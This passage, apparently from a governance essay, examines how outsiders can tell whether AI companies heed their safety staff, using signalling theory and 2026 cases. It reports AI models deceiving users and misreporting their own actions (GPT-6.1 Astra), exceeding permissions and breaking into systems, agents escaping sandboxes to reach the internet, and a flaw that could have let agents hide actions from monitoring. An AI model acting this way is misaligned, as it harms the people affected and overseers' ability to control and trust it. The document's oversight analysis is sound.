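| Decisions changed after a challenge | Assessors challenged 12 decisions last year and managers changed 5 | Staff raise only the objections they expect to win |
| Releases delayed or cancelled | One launch moved by three weeks | The product was late anyway |
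| Resources delivered against resources promised | The safety team got 6 of the 10 testers it was promised | Managers count people who mostly do other work |
| Findings closed on time | Engineers closed 18 of 24 findings by the original deadline | Managers extend deadlines or close findings without a new test |
| Later careers of those who objected | Six of the seven people who objected in writing still work there two years later | People also leave for unrelated reasons |

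Rosenbacke and colleagues think the number of decisions changed after a challenge is the best indicator of control. They point out that a release follows perhaps hundreds of earlier decisions, such as which tests to run and which incidents to class as minor. A tester who gets an exposed password added to the practice network in March may prevent a dispute over the launch in June, but a count of delayed releases would not include that change.

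The record has to show that staff raised their objections before the decision. If staff logged them afterwards, the record shows only that somebody heard them.

The original deadline is the right one for judging whether a finding is overdue. Before the Columbia accident, NASA's managers gave themselves until after the next launch to deal with falling foam, then postponed that deadline. A count based on the latest deadline would have shown nothing overdue.

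Someone other than the person who fixed a problem should confirm that the fix works. In October 2026, METR and Redwood Research said they had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, one of which agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the two organisations it had patched all the weaknesses that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). An outsider should list such findings as "closed, according to the company".

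### Why a count of stops misleads

Stopped releases are the easiest of these things to count, but the number depends on how many dangerous releases people propose, how many of them the assessors catch, and how often managers listen. Suppose two companies each propose 20 releases a year:

| | Careful company | Careless company |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Dangerous releases proposed | 1 | 10 |
| Share the assessors catch | 90% | 50% |
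| Share of those warnings that managers heed | 100% | 40% |
| Dangerous releases stopped, on average | 0.9 | 2 |
| Dangerous releases that go ahead, on average | 0.1 | 8 |

The careless company stops more than twice as many releases as the careful one, but it also lets through 80 times as many dangerous ones. At the careful company, engineers fix most problems before anyone proposes a launch, so few launches need to be stopped.

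A low count can also come from tests that miss the danger. After Claude models broke into real computer systems during tests, Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits "did not warn us that misalignment of this severity was present". Misalignment means behaviour that a model's developers did not intend. The lack of a stop therefore does not show whether executives would have listened to a warning.

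The share of warnings that managers heed is the most informative row, but only someone with access to the internal record can calculate it. An outsider who has only the number of stops should at least ask how long each one lasted and what the company gave up, since a one-day halt to an experiment and the cancellation of a major product each count as one stop.

### OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

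On 28 September 2026 OpenAI said it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. The model was an update to GPT-6 Astra, released earlier in September. It was better at complex tasks and less likely to stop before finishing, but internal tests found two faults.

Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that the new model was more deceptive than its predecessor and in some tests did not accurately report what it had done. According to Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch*, it also sometimes carried on without asking the user's permission and used outside tools or services when that could be unsafe. The invented repair model had a similar fault when it used passwords it found in log files.

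Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained the decision publicly, saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar". Associated Press (2026) reports that OpenAI's own researchers had voiced the concerns. Having the head of safety give the explanation is a mildly good sign, because executives would find it awkward to contradict her later. But she may not have made the decision herself. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework the chief executive decides, and the press reports do not say who did so here.

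OpenAI did not say how much the decision cost. It gave up a launch in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding product, and announced this the day before its annual developer conference, where a new model would have been an obvious attraction. However, customers could still use GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI plans to build later versions from the same underlying model, so it probably lost some time and sales but not most of what it had spent on training.

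The decision looks like the work of a functioning safety team. The researchers had specific findings, compared the model with the previous one, and reported in time for the company to cancel a planned launch.

A sceptic would point to the timing of OpenAI's decision. A Senate subcommittee was about to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents, and Florida's attorney general had been suing OpenAI since June, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn't be trusted*. AI executives were due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI had also recently admitted that its agents had breached an Australian health statistics site and American government websites, according to Kobie's (2026) *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries*. That week, even a company that cared only about its reputation would have hesitated to release a model known to exceed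 its permissions.

Both explanations may be right, since outside scrutiny makes a warning riskier to ignore. A year earlier, the researchers might have lost the argument with the same test results.

The faults were also bad for business, because customers don't want an assistant that misreports its own work. Ahlawat and colleagues found that AI ethics staff mostly got their way on problems they could present as product flaws or legal risks, and these faults were both. OpenAI did launch the flattering version of GPT-4o, which was a harder test of whether assessments change decisions because trial users liked it and only some of the testers had doubts.

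So the shelving is good evidence that an internal assessment could change a release at OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, but weaker evidence that one would in a quiet year or against a popular product. The emails from before 28 September would help settle this. If a senior executive argued for launching and lost, the safety staff had real influence. If nobody wanted to launch by then, the safety staff may only have confirmed a decision the company's lawyers and product managers had already made.

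### The pauses of August and September

OpenAI and Anthropic also paused some of their training that summer and autumn. Much of it was reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error to earn rewards.

| Company and date of announcement | What it paused | How the pause ended |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI, 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | It resumed after two weeks with wider monitoring |
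| OpenAI, 18 August | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | The run was still on hold at the time of the announcement |
| Anthropic, 31 August | Some training of unreleased models, and outside hacking tests of them | It resumed most of this work after several weeks, with new safeguards |
| OpenAI, late September | Training and testing of its most capable models | It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days |

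OpenAI's August pause was partial, and smaller-scale training continued (Fortune, 2026). But OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) says the stricter security caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of that cost is permanent, because the new monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what the monitored models use. A lasting expense of that size is better evidence of a changed decision than a two-week pause.

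Anthropic's public statements were a poor guide to what it was doing. Days before OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). On 31 August it disclosed that it had paused some training for several weeks, so the pause had probably already begun when it made that claim. Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) reports that Anthropic had resumed most of the work by the time of the disclosure.

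Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also moved about 150 product engineers to security work, starting in April. That was months before the company knew that its models had broken into anyone's systems. The move is therefore better evidence of foresight than the pause, although a company also has commercial reasons to protect its computers.

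The end of OpenAI's September pause is the best documented. The pause began after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI then had teams of AI agents try to escape from its closed research environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the live internet. OpenAI says it fixed the flaws and improved its monitoring before it resumed training (The Tribune, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*). It is reassuring that the company searched for more problems rather than fixing only the one it knew about. But OpenAI decided for itself when the fixes were good enough, and it published this account three weeks after it resumed training.

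Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the companies still lacked serious preventative controls. He wanted slowdowns that outsiders could predict and verify, "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

These pauses mostly followed breaches, so they are weak evidence of how the companies treat a warning when nothing has gone wrong yet. OpenAI's August pause is a partial exception because the finding about Astra's hacking ability was one of its two stated causes. OpenAI says it chose to pause for safety despite the competitive disadvantage. Anthropic's later delay may be another exception, since the company says it made that decision independently of any security incident. The six-week delay moved the start of training for its next main model from November to January 2027, according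 to InfoCity's *Anthropic поставил на паузу обучение новой модели Claude* (2026).

Anthropic's filing for its planned share sale also describes a delay of more than a month in training a new base model, which may be the same one. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026) reports that the filing warns such pauses could delay revenue and leave the company behind its competitors. Investors can sue over false statements in a filing like this, so it deserves more trust than a blog post. However, the stated purpose of the delay was to prevent theft of the model's weights and other intellectual property. Preventing theft protects the company's most valuable asset as well as the public, so a company indifferent to public safety might have done the same.

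### What OpenAI promised the Superalignment team

Outsiders can check a promise of resources more easily than a motive, if the company states the promise precisely. In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems much cleverer than themselves. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, led the team. OpenAI promised to devote 20% of the computing power it had secured by then to this work over four years.

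Both leaders left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team and moved its work into other research groups. Fortune reported that month, citing about half a dozen unnamed people, that the team had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests for more compute. Leike had already written publicly that his team was sometimes "struggling for compute".

The promise of 20% over four years was open to interpretation. It could mean equal amounts each year, or very little until the last one. After ten months, OpenAI could have replied that it still had more than three years to deliver. The 20% was also based on the company's computing power in July 2023, so if that grew fivefold, the promised amount would be only 4% of the total.

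Even so, the shortfall is fairly well supported. Leike, who ran the team, made a specific complaint under his own name, and the unnamed sources gave a similar account. OpenAI could have weakened that evidence by publishing how much computing power the team had received.

The dissolution alone is weaker evidence. OpenAI also disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which advised on how prepared the company and the world were for very capable AI, when the team's head, Miles Brundage, left in October 2024. A company can have good reasons to spread specialists among other groups, which also applies to the later dispute over the Preparedness team. An outsider should check whether the specialists kept their budget and continued the same work. If a company cuts a team's computing power a few months before disbanding it, the reorganisation probably completed a demotion that was already under way.

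A 2026 example shows how to record a promise that was only partly kept. On 12 September Sam Altman pledged to match Anthropic's offer to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four research groups, including METR and Apollo Research. The groups get access to models, source code, training data and staff, but only as far as each assessment needs it. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the pledge.

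He is right about the wording, but having four credible groups inside the company within about two months fulfils a substantial part of Altman's promise. Apollo will have six people there for four months and will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. Outsiders will be able to judge the access better from the reports than from the pledge or the agreements.

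### Resignations

People who leave a company in protest often know things that outsiders don't, but they may not know whether managers heeded a particular assessment. Leike knew whether his own team had enough computing power, but when he wrote that safety at OpenAI had "taken a backseat to shiny products", he was making a broader judgement that a colleague with the same facts could dispute. He joined Anthropic, a competitor, later that month, but he had already made his complaint, and the reports about computing power matched it.

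Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 shows that a well-informed person thought the whole AI race too dangerous, but it is weak evidence about whether Anthropic ignores its safety staff. He worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and had also worked at OpenAI. He said the AI companies were "gambling with our lives". According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, METR's public report on the Hugging Face breach had shaken him days before he resigned, so he was moved partly by published information about a rival company.

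Evan Hubinger stayed at Anthropic, where he leads the team that looks for ways its alignment methods could fail. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that he put the risk of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%, and that he said Anthropic does not yet have a plan for aligning AI much smarter than people. Coxon and Hubinger seem to agree that the danger is grave. They may differ mainly on whether a worried person does more good inside the company, so outsiders should not take staying as a sign of confidence in it.

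Hubinger's remarks are useful partly because they embarrass his employer, Anthropic. He was able to make them and keep his job, which also counts slightly in Anthropic's favour, but a well-known team leader has more protection than a junior tester.

Only a small and unusual group of the people who know how a company treats safety speak about it in public. Suppose two companies each have 200 researchers, and that 4 at the well-run company and 40 at the badly run one have serious doubts about how managers treat safety. Half of the doubters leave, and one in ten of those says why in public. The expected number of public resignations is 0.2 at the well-run company and 2 at the badly run one, so even one is a reason to worry.

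But if the badly run company penalises criticism so heavily that only one in a hundred leavers speaks, it too can expect 0.2, and outsiders can no longer tell the companies apart. In May 2024, for example, Vox reported that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise it or risk losing shares they had already earned. OpenAI then dropped the practice. An outsider should find out what leavers had to sign before drawing conclusions from their silence.

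More people sign open letters than resign, because they have much less to lose by signing. Nolan reports that more than 1,100 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta signed a 2026 letter asking the American government to help build a way of slowing AI development if necessary. That number makes it hard to dismiss the worry as the view of a few unhappy people. But Dario Amodei signed too, and OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the letter within hours of its publication, so a signature is not evidence of a dispute with management.

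### What happens to the people who object

The three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed around the start of October had raised objections inside the company. Tomek Korbak says he had warned that METR would not get enough access to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and OpenAI then put him on the team working with METR. Mikita Balesni says he had discussed a proposal to keep models' reasoning readable with a board member and a senior executive. Both could apparently reach people with power for a while.

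Korbak later wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job, according to the Associated Press article *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). Hindustan Times reports that he and Balesni had used disappearing messages with an outside researcher on Signal, a messaging app OpenAI had not approved for this. OpenAI says this was not the only reason for the dismissals and that it fired no one for raising safety concerns.

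Jasmine Wang says OpenAI told her the reason was that she had repeatedly opened an executive's email. She says she had asked the company almost a year earlier to remove her access, and that she opened one sensitive message by mistake and reported it at once. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company had no problem with the access itself, so it is unclear what in her conduct the company objected to.

Three disputed cases can't establish a pattern, so a board member could compare the departure rate of everyone who objected in writing over two years with that of colleagues of similar rank. Suppose 3 of 10 objectors have left, compared with 10% of their colleagues. If objecting made no difference, at least 3 of the 10 would still leave about 7% of the time. That is suspicious enough to justify reading the files, but it doesn't show that managers punished anyone.

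If the dismissals have frightened other staff, as the three researchers warned, OpenAI's directors may soon see fewer complaints and mistake this for improvement.

The best evidence against that mistake comes from corporate hotlines. In *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (2020), Stephen Stubben and Kyle Welch analysed more than a million reports that employees of American public companies had made through systems run by one large provider, NAVEX Global. Companies whose employees used these systems more had less legal trouble later. An increase of one standard deviation in use was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over the following three years.

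The study can't show that the reports prevented the lawsuits, since a well-managed company may both encourage reports and break fewer laws. Most hotline reports also concern matters such as harassment, theft or accounting, and a danger nobody has seen before may be harder to report and investigate. But the result makes it unwise to treat a large number of internal warnings as a bad sign, or a sudden fall in them as a good one.

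## Weighing the signals together

An outsider who checks the reporting line, the published documents and the changed decisions will often get mixed results. For example, the head of safety may report to the board while the system card contains nothing unfavourable. Signalling theory, the study of how people convey what others can't observe directly, helps the outsider decide how much each result should count.

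### Why a signal has to cost a faker more

The classic model, from Spence's *Job Market Signaling* (1973), describes an employer who cannot tell able applicants from less able ones before hiring them. An able worker is worth 2 to the employer and a less able one is worth 1. Anyone can buy education, which in this example does not improve their work. Each unit costs a less able applicant 1 and an able applicant 0.5. The employer pays 2 to people with enough education and 1 to everyone else.

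Suppose "enough" means 1.5 units. A less able applicant who studied ends up with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, less than the 1 he gets without studying. An able applicant ends up with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so she studies, and the employer can tell them apart. If the employer asks for only 0.8 units, the less able applicant also gains by studying (2 − 0.8 = 1.2), and the diploma no longer distinguishes the two. If the employer asks for 2.5 units, even the able applicant doesn't study. In this example the signal works only when the requirement lies between 1 and 2.

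Outsiders can judge a safety function in a similar way. If the network company wants to heed its testers, a three-week delay costs it sales but gets it a safer model, which it values. A company that keeps testers for show would lose the same sales and gain only some reputation, so it is less likely to delay.

Spence also showed that everyone may acquire a signal from which employers learn nothing. If employers assume the worst about people without a diploma, both groups may get one just to avoid that assumption. Having a chief risk officer had probably become this kind of signal among large American banks by 2008, when every bank in Ellul and Yerramilli's sample had one.

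In Spence's model, employers eventually learn how good their workers are and correct any mistaken beliefs about education. Outsiders judging a safety function rarely get that chance, because a company can ignore its testers for years without an accident. They may keep trusting a worthless signal for a long time.

*Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (Számadó, Zachar and colleagues, 2023) uses a mathematical model of animal communication to show that a signal can be honest without harming the sender, and can even benefit it. Honesty depends on the trade-off a dishonest sender would face. Outsiders therefore shouldn't be impressed by how much a company spends on a safety conference, since the conference costs a careless company as much as a careful one.

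### Four ways of paying

*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applies these ideas to AI. Toner was a director of OpenAI at the time. The report uses the four kinds of costly signal that the political scientist Quek set out in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (2020). They differ in when the sender bears the cost and whether the cost depends on what the sender does later.

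| Kind | When the company pays | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Tying hands | Later, and only if it breaks its word | A public promise to report on risks every six months |
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Building a copy of a hospital's network for safety tests |
| Instalment costs | Over time, whatever else it does | Monitoring that uses a lot of computing power |
| Reducible costs | Now, but it recovers some of the money if it follows through | A tool for reading a model's reasoning, which saves work only if testers use it |

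Quek tested how convincing each kind of signal is on 1,707 American adults, who read about a country that threatened war over territory. The signal's cost to the country was 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and participants rated from 0 to 6 how likely the country was to carry out the threat. With sunk costs, the average ratings were 3.42, 2.99 and 4.27, and the small drop between the first two could easily be chance. Tying hands and instalment costs followed the same pattern, with a low-cost signal no more convincing than one that had no cost. Only reducible costs helped even when they were low, with ratings of 3.11, 4.04 and 4.95.

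The experiment measured what people find convincing about an invented war, and investors may judge a company differently. But the participants reacted sensibly to signals that required little sacrifice, because a company that gives up very little for safety provides little evidence that it would give up more.

Anthropic held back its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product. In *Decoding Intentions*, Imbrie and colleagues count the revenue Anthropic gave up as an instalment cost. Dario Amodei has since said that the choice lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI, according to Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT*. He has an obvious reason to tell the story that way, and nobody can know how well an earlier Claude would have sold. Still, a company that only wanted to look careful could have found a much cheaper way to do so.

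### Ranking the signals

The table runs from the easiest signal to fake to the hardest.

| Signal | What it would cost a company that ignores its safety staff |
| --- | --- |
| A statement that safety comes first | Nothing |
| A head of safety who reports to the board | A salary and some awkward meetings |
| A detailed safety framework | Staff time, and embarrassment or a fine if someone catches a breach |
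| A veto that the company has promised a regulator it will keep | Little until the safety staff use it, then a launch or a public fight |
| An unfavourable finding published before the decision | Sales, and giving critics a reason to oppose the launch |
| Outside reviewers who may publish what they find | Control over what the public learns |
| A long delay or a cancelled release because of an assessment | Months of revenue, and perhaps the lead over a competitor |

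*Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* (Rosenstock, 2023) argues that a declaration of good intentions can't work as a signal unless the companies that make it also behave differently, which is why the statement is at the top. The rest of the order is a judgement, and some cases won't fit it. For example, a company gives up less by postponing a product that nobody wanted than by publishing a bad test result about a popular one.

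Signals can also become easier to fake over time. *Does AI Cheapen Talk?*, a study of hiring and start-up investing, estimates that when applicants could use ChatGPT, employers and investors became 4% to 9% less accurate at judging them. A long, fluent safety framework may no longer show even that someone spent weeks on it.

### A calculation with invented numbers

A signal that is expensive to fake is evidence of sincerity because insincere companies will rarely send it. GreaterWrong's *Signaling* page includes both cost and evidence in its definition of a signal, an action "more likely or less costly if the information is true". An outsider can therefore put a rough probability on each signal and combine them.

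Suppose a safety function is either effective (managers usually heed its sound warnings), mismanaged or cosmetic. All the numbers below are invented. Before looking at any signals, an outsider gives these three states probabilities of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30.

The signals are easiest to weigh by picturing 10,000 companies. The percentages in each row are the assumed chances that an effective, mismanaged or cosmetic safety function, in that order, would show the signal.

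| Companies remaining | Effective | Mismanaged | Cosmetic | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All companies | 3,000 | 4,000 | 3,000 | 10,000 |
| Those with a senior reporting line (70%, 50%, 40%) | 2,100 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 5,300 |
| Those that have also made a costly delay (50%, 20%, 5%) | 1,050 | 400 | 60 | 1,510 |
| Those that have also published an unfavourable finding before the decision (60%, 40%, 10%) | 630 | 160 | 6 | 796 |

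Each probability is a number in the table divided by its row total. Among companies with a senior reporting line, 2,100 out of 5,300 have an effective function, or about 0.40. The probabilities of the other two states are 0.38 and 0.23. The outsider started at 0.30 for an effective function, so seeing the organisation chart raises the estimate by only ten percentage points.

The costly delay shifts the probabilities much more than the senior reporting line does, because an effective function is ten times as likely as a cosmetic one to go with such a delay, but less than twice as likely to go with such a reporting line. The delay raises the probability of an effective function to 1,050 out of 1,510, or about 0.70, and leaves 0.26 for a mismanaged function and 0.04 for a cosmetic one. Adding the published finding changes these to about 0.79, 0.20 and 0.01.

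So the three signals almost rule out a cosmetic safety function but still leave a one in five chance that the function is mismanaged. Costly signals are better evidence of a company's good intentions than of its competence. A sincere company may delay one launch for good reasons and then overlook the next warning because it sits unread in someone's inbox.

### When one decision produces two signals

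Multiplying the chances in this way assumes that the signals are independent once we know whether the safety function is real. But one decision often produces several signals. The University of Maryland's *The Deferral Trap* reports that in April 2026 Anthropic published a system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had decided not to release broadly because of its hacking ability. Withholding the model and publishing the finding about its hacking ability are linked signals, because the finding was Anthropic's reason for withholding the model and the company had to publish something about it. A bad result also does less commercial damage when the model isn't on general sale.

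If a company published its finding only because of the delay, the finding adds no evidence, and the calculation stops at 0.70, 0.26 and 0.04. If the two are only partly connected, the probability of an effective function will usually fall between 0.70 and 0.79. To judge how closely they are connected, the outsider can ask whether a company with a cosmetic function would also have published the finding after announcing the delay. If so, the finding should count for very little.

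### Changing one assumption

The most questionable assumption is that only 5% of cosmetic safety functions are accompanied by a costly delay. Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, regards alarm about unreleased models as a publicity routine, which he sums up in *The revenge of Claude Mythos* as "Scare, hype, release." If he is right, the attention a delay attracts can offset its cost, and companies that ignore their safety staff will use delays more often than assumed.

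Suppose 20% of them do. The 60 companies with a cosmetic function in the third row become 240, and the probabilities after the delay are about 0.62, 0.24 and 0.14. The chance that the function is cosmetic has risen from 0.04 to 0.14. If the published finding is independent evidence, it lowers that chance to 0.03, and the function is still probably effective, with a probability of 0.77.

The outsider's opinion of delays therefore matters most when there is little other evidence. Events during the delay can also help explain it. Publicity is a poor explanation if customers left for a competitor, but Marcus's argument is more plausible if the company released the model two weeks later to great excitement.

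### Gaming the checklist

Companies will learn which signals outsiders reward. Rosenstock warns that a signal may then stop indicating the behaviour it used to. Her argument is conceptual and not based on data, but it is easy to see how this could happen here. If regulators gave credit for unfavourable findings, the network company could report that its model sometimes misspells the names of machines and leave out the stolen passwords. If half of all companies with cosmetic safety functions published unfavourable findings, against 60% of those with effective ones, outsiders could learn almost nothing from the fact that a company had published one.

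Even a well-designed scorecard can mislead people who use it for the wrong purpose. When Stanford researchers scored OpenAI's GPT-4 on transparency, one point was for disclosing any steps the developer takes to augment its training data. A developer could earn that point by reporting that it takes none. That is fair in a test of disclosure, but someone who reads the total as a measure of care would be crediting the developer for disclosure alone.

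One defence is to look for signals the company didn't mean to send. Rosenstock points out that companies can't choose which of their actions other people treat as evidence. For example, job advertisements may show that the safety team has been trying to fill the same tester position for a year. An outsider can also change the questions from year to year and ask for the records behind the answers.

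### Reading silence

Suppose the outsider knows only that a company has never published an unfavourable finding. With the same invented numbers, this would be true of 40% of effective functions, 60% of mismanaged ones and 90% of cosmetic ones. The silence would count against the company, because the probability of an effective function would fall from 0.30 to about 0.19 and that of a mismanaged one from 0.40 to about 0.38, while that of a cosmetic one would rise from 0.30 to about 0.43.

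But companies may be silent for other reasons. OpenAI withheld details of how it had built GPT-4's training data, citing both competition and safety. A company with 15 employees may have nobody to write a system card, and its head of safety may have many other duties. If such reasons are so common that only 10%, 7% and 2% of the three groups ever publish a bad finding, silence barely changes the probabilities, leaving them at about 0.29, 0.40 and 0.31. An outsider should therefore compare a silent company with others of the same size that do similar work.

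Governments can make a company's silence about safety harder to interpret. On 30 June 2026, the US Department of Commerce lifted its restrictions on Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two Anthropic models that had raised security concerns, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). One argument in the online forum discussion *american government takes down claude fable* was that such restrictions encourage companies to under-report what their models can do, or to test them less. That is speculation about motives, but the incentive is real, because if an alarming test result can get a product banned, even a company that listens to its safety staff has a reason to keep quiet.

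### Old signals and separate risks

A signal can also go out of date. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) studies how the United States might convince its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. Two problems it identifies also apply to companies. The sender's character can change, for instance when new people take over, and the stakes can outgrow what the sender gave up to send the signal. A company that gave up three weeks of sales in 2024 showed what its managers at the time would sacrifice when the product was that size. Its current managers may behave differently when the product is worth a hundred times as much.

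A safety function can also be real for some risks and not for others. Spence noted that education might be a good signal for some jobs and useless for others. The textbook chapter *Signalling* gives an example from finance in which someone with two hidden characteristics needs two signals to reveal them. In April 2025, OpenAI's safety tests could block a launch over malicious use, but its testers' doubts about GPT-4o's personality could not.

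An outsider should therefore do the calculation separately for each risk and count only the signals relevant to that risk. If the network company delays a launch because its model uses stolen passwords, that is good evidence that its managers take hacking seriously, but much weaker evidence that they would listen to a tester who found the model copying patients' records into its repair reports.

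## Making an assessment hard to ignore

People who run a safety function or write its assessments usually can't give themselves a veto or choose their own boss, but they can sometimes persuade a company to adopt rules that make a warning awkward to ignore. Most of these rules take little money or effort, though a company can turn any of them into a formality if it wants to.

### Agreeing on the response before the test

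People agree on a limit most easily before they know whose launch it will delay. In March, the heads of safety and products at the invented network company could agree in writing that if the repair model exceeds its permissions in 5 or more of 50 test runs, the company will sell only the adviser version until engineers fix the fault.

The agreement should also specify when testers will run the tests. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends reporting on a model at regular intervals, after each set increase in computing power, and whenever it shows an ability from an agreed list. In the company frameworks she compared, OpenAI's called for new tests whenever effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) doubled, Anthropic's whenever it grew fourfold, and Google DeepMind's whenever it grew sixfold. Over a 64-fold increase, OpenAI would run six rounds of tests, Anthropic three, and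 Google DeepMind two.

Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that rules only shift people's discretion to how they define and measure whatever triggers the response. For example, engineers might be allowed to rerun a test until the model passes. A model that exceeds its permissions in 12% of runs on average would stay under the limit of 5 about 27% of the time on a single attempt, but would pass within three attempts about 61% of the time. The agreement therefore has to fix the number of attempts in advance, much as medical researchers register what will count as success before a trial begins.

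A company can also stay within every limit and still carry unanswered questions from one model to the next. Rosenbacke and colleagues call this review debt. They suggest that the company publish a list of what staff must finish before the next big step, such as specified tests and reviews of serious incidents.

### A duty to answer

Limits help only with dangers that somebody foresaw. OpenAI, for example, had no limit for a chatbot that "felt slightly off". For unforeseen dangers, a company can require the decision owner to answer each formal safety warning in writing by a fixed date. In a useful answer, she says whether she accepts the finding, what she will do, why, and what evidence would change her mind.

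The rule has to specify what happens if she doesn't reply. If the launch goes ahead anyway, she loses nothing by leaving the memo in her inbox. If the launch waits for her answer, she will probably read the memo that afternoon.

Answering warnings need not take much time. The invented assessors described earlier raised 14 warnings per 100 releases, which would take seven working days to answer at half a day each. To keep out frivolous warnings, the company could limit the duty to those signed by the head of safety, and let staff appeal if she won't sign theirs.

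A decision owner can meet a duty to respond without addressing the warning, by writing "noted" or answering a different question. When two OpenAI employees complained about poor monitoring, the reported reply was about the release schedule. Whoever wrote the warning therefore needs a way to contest a reply that doesn't address it.

Hastings-Woodhouse distinguishes channels that only report dissent to leaders from channels that have to resolve it. Her main example of the second kind is the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Differing Professional Opinions process, in which a three-person panel reviews the dispute. Ideally, the panel's members have technical expertise in the subject and come from outside the dissenter's chain of command. A dissenter who is unhappy with the decision can appeal. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends a similar process for a government AI project, but a company could use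 one too.

### A sample decision record

A decision record puts the warning and the response to it in one place. The version Rosenbacke and colleagues propose shows who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who decided, whether the company could still stop or undo the decision, and what happened afterwards. Staff fill in everything but the last part before anyone acts.

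The network company's entry might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Decision | Sell the full repair model from 22 June |
| Decision owner | Helen Marsh, head of products |
| Evidence | Testers' memo, 1 June. The model used a password without permission in 6 of 50 runs. The true rate is probably between 6% and 24%. |
| Challenge | Peter Lindqvist, head of safety, 2 June. Sell only the adviser version until the model asks before opening a new machine. |
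| Answer, due 5 June | Marsh, 4 June. Accepts the finding but rejects the recommendation, because customers' own access controls should keep the model out of sensitive machines. |
| What would change the decision | Any of the first ten customers says the model's account could reach payroll or medical records |
| Can the company undo it? | Partly. It can switch the model off within an hour but can't recover data the model has copied. |
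| Follow-up | Lindqvist's team asks the ten customers by 12 June |
| Outcome | Two customers said yes. Marsh switched to the adviser version on 15 June. |

Marsh overrode the warning for a respectable reason. Writing the reason down turned it into a claim that someone could check, and checking it changed the decision a week before the launch. The record would have protected her if all ten customers had said no and something else had gone wrong later.

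Rosenbacke and colleagues propose giving an independent supervisor the full record and the public a summary. The summary would name the decision owner but not the people who objected, so that a junior tester could object without being punished. If harm followed, reviewers would judge the decision by whether the company had disclosed the evidence, stated the uncertainty, answered the warning and refrained from retaliating against the critic, rather than by the outcome.

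A company can weaken the record by naming a committee as the owner or by recording only the final decision to release. Too much personal blame is also harmful. Rosenbacke and colleagues point out that people who fear for their careers choose whatever is easiest to defend, and they may write the record with a future lawsuit in mind.

The same paper proposes a register of every AI agent a company runs, in which each agent has a named owner, a one-line purpose, only the permissions that purpose needs, and an expiry date. With such a register, OpenAI's on-call staff would have known whom to ring on 27 June, when they found that agents in a hacking test were using the message board.

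### Escalation to the board

Some decision owners will refuse to answer or will answer badly. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest a written escalation path that takes a concern to a named senior person, then to the board, then to an independent body, with a time limit at each step. At the network company, an unanswered memo could go to the chief executive after three working days and to a director after three more, still leaving almost two weeks before the launch.

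An assessment is harder to ignore if a rule sends it up the chain of command automatically. Under such a rule, Rodney Rocha's concern about the space shuttle Columbia would have reached the managers above his superiors without his having to email them.

The United States government had a similar problem with urgent intelligence. In 1959 it set up CRITIC, a system in which any official could write a warning and the National Security Agency sent it to all its recipients at once. According to a declassified report cited by Hastings-Woodhouse, the average time for a warning to reach the White House fell from nine and a half hours to less than one hour within the system's first year.

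Delivering warnings quickly doesn't help if the directors don't deal with them. A board that receives 40 escalated memos in one folder, with a summary by the executive criticised in them, will probably just approve the summary. The minutes should therefore record what the directors decided about each warning, and the person who wrote the warning should get a copy of that entry.

### Internal audit

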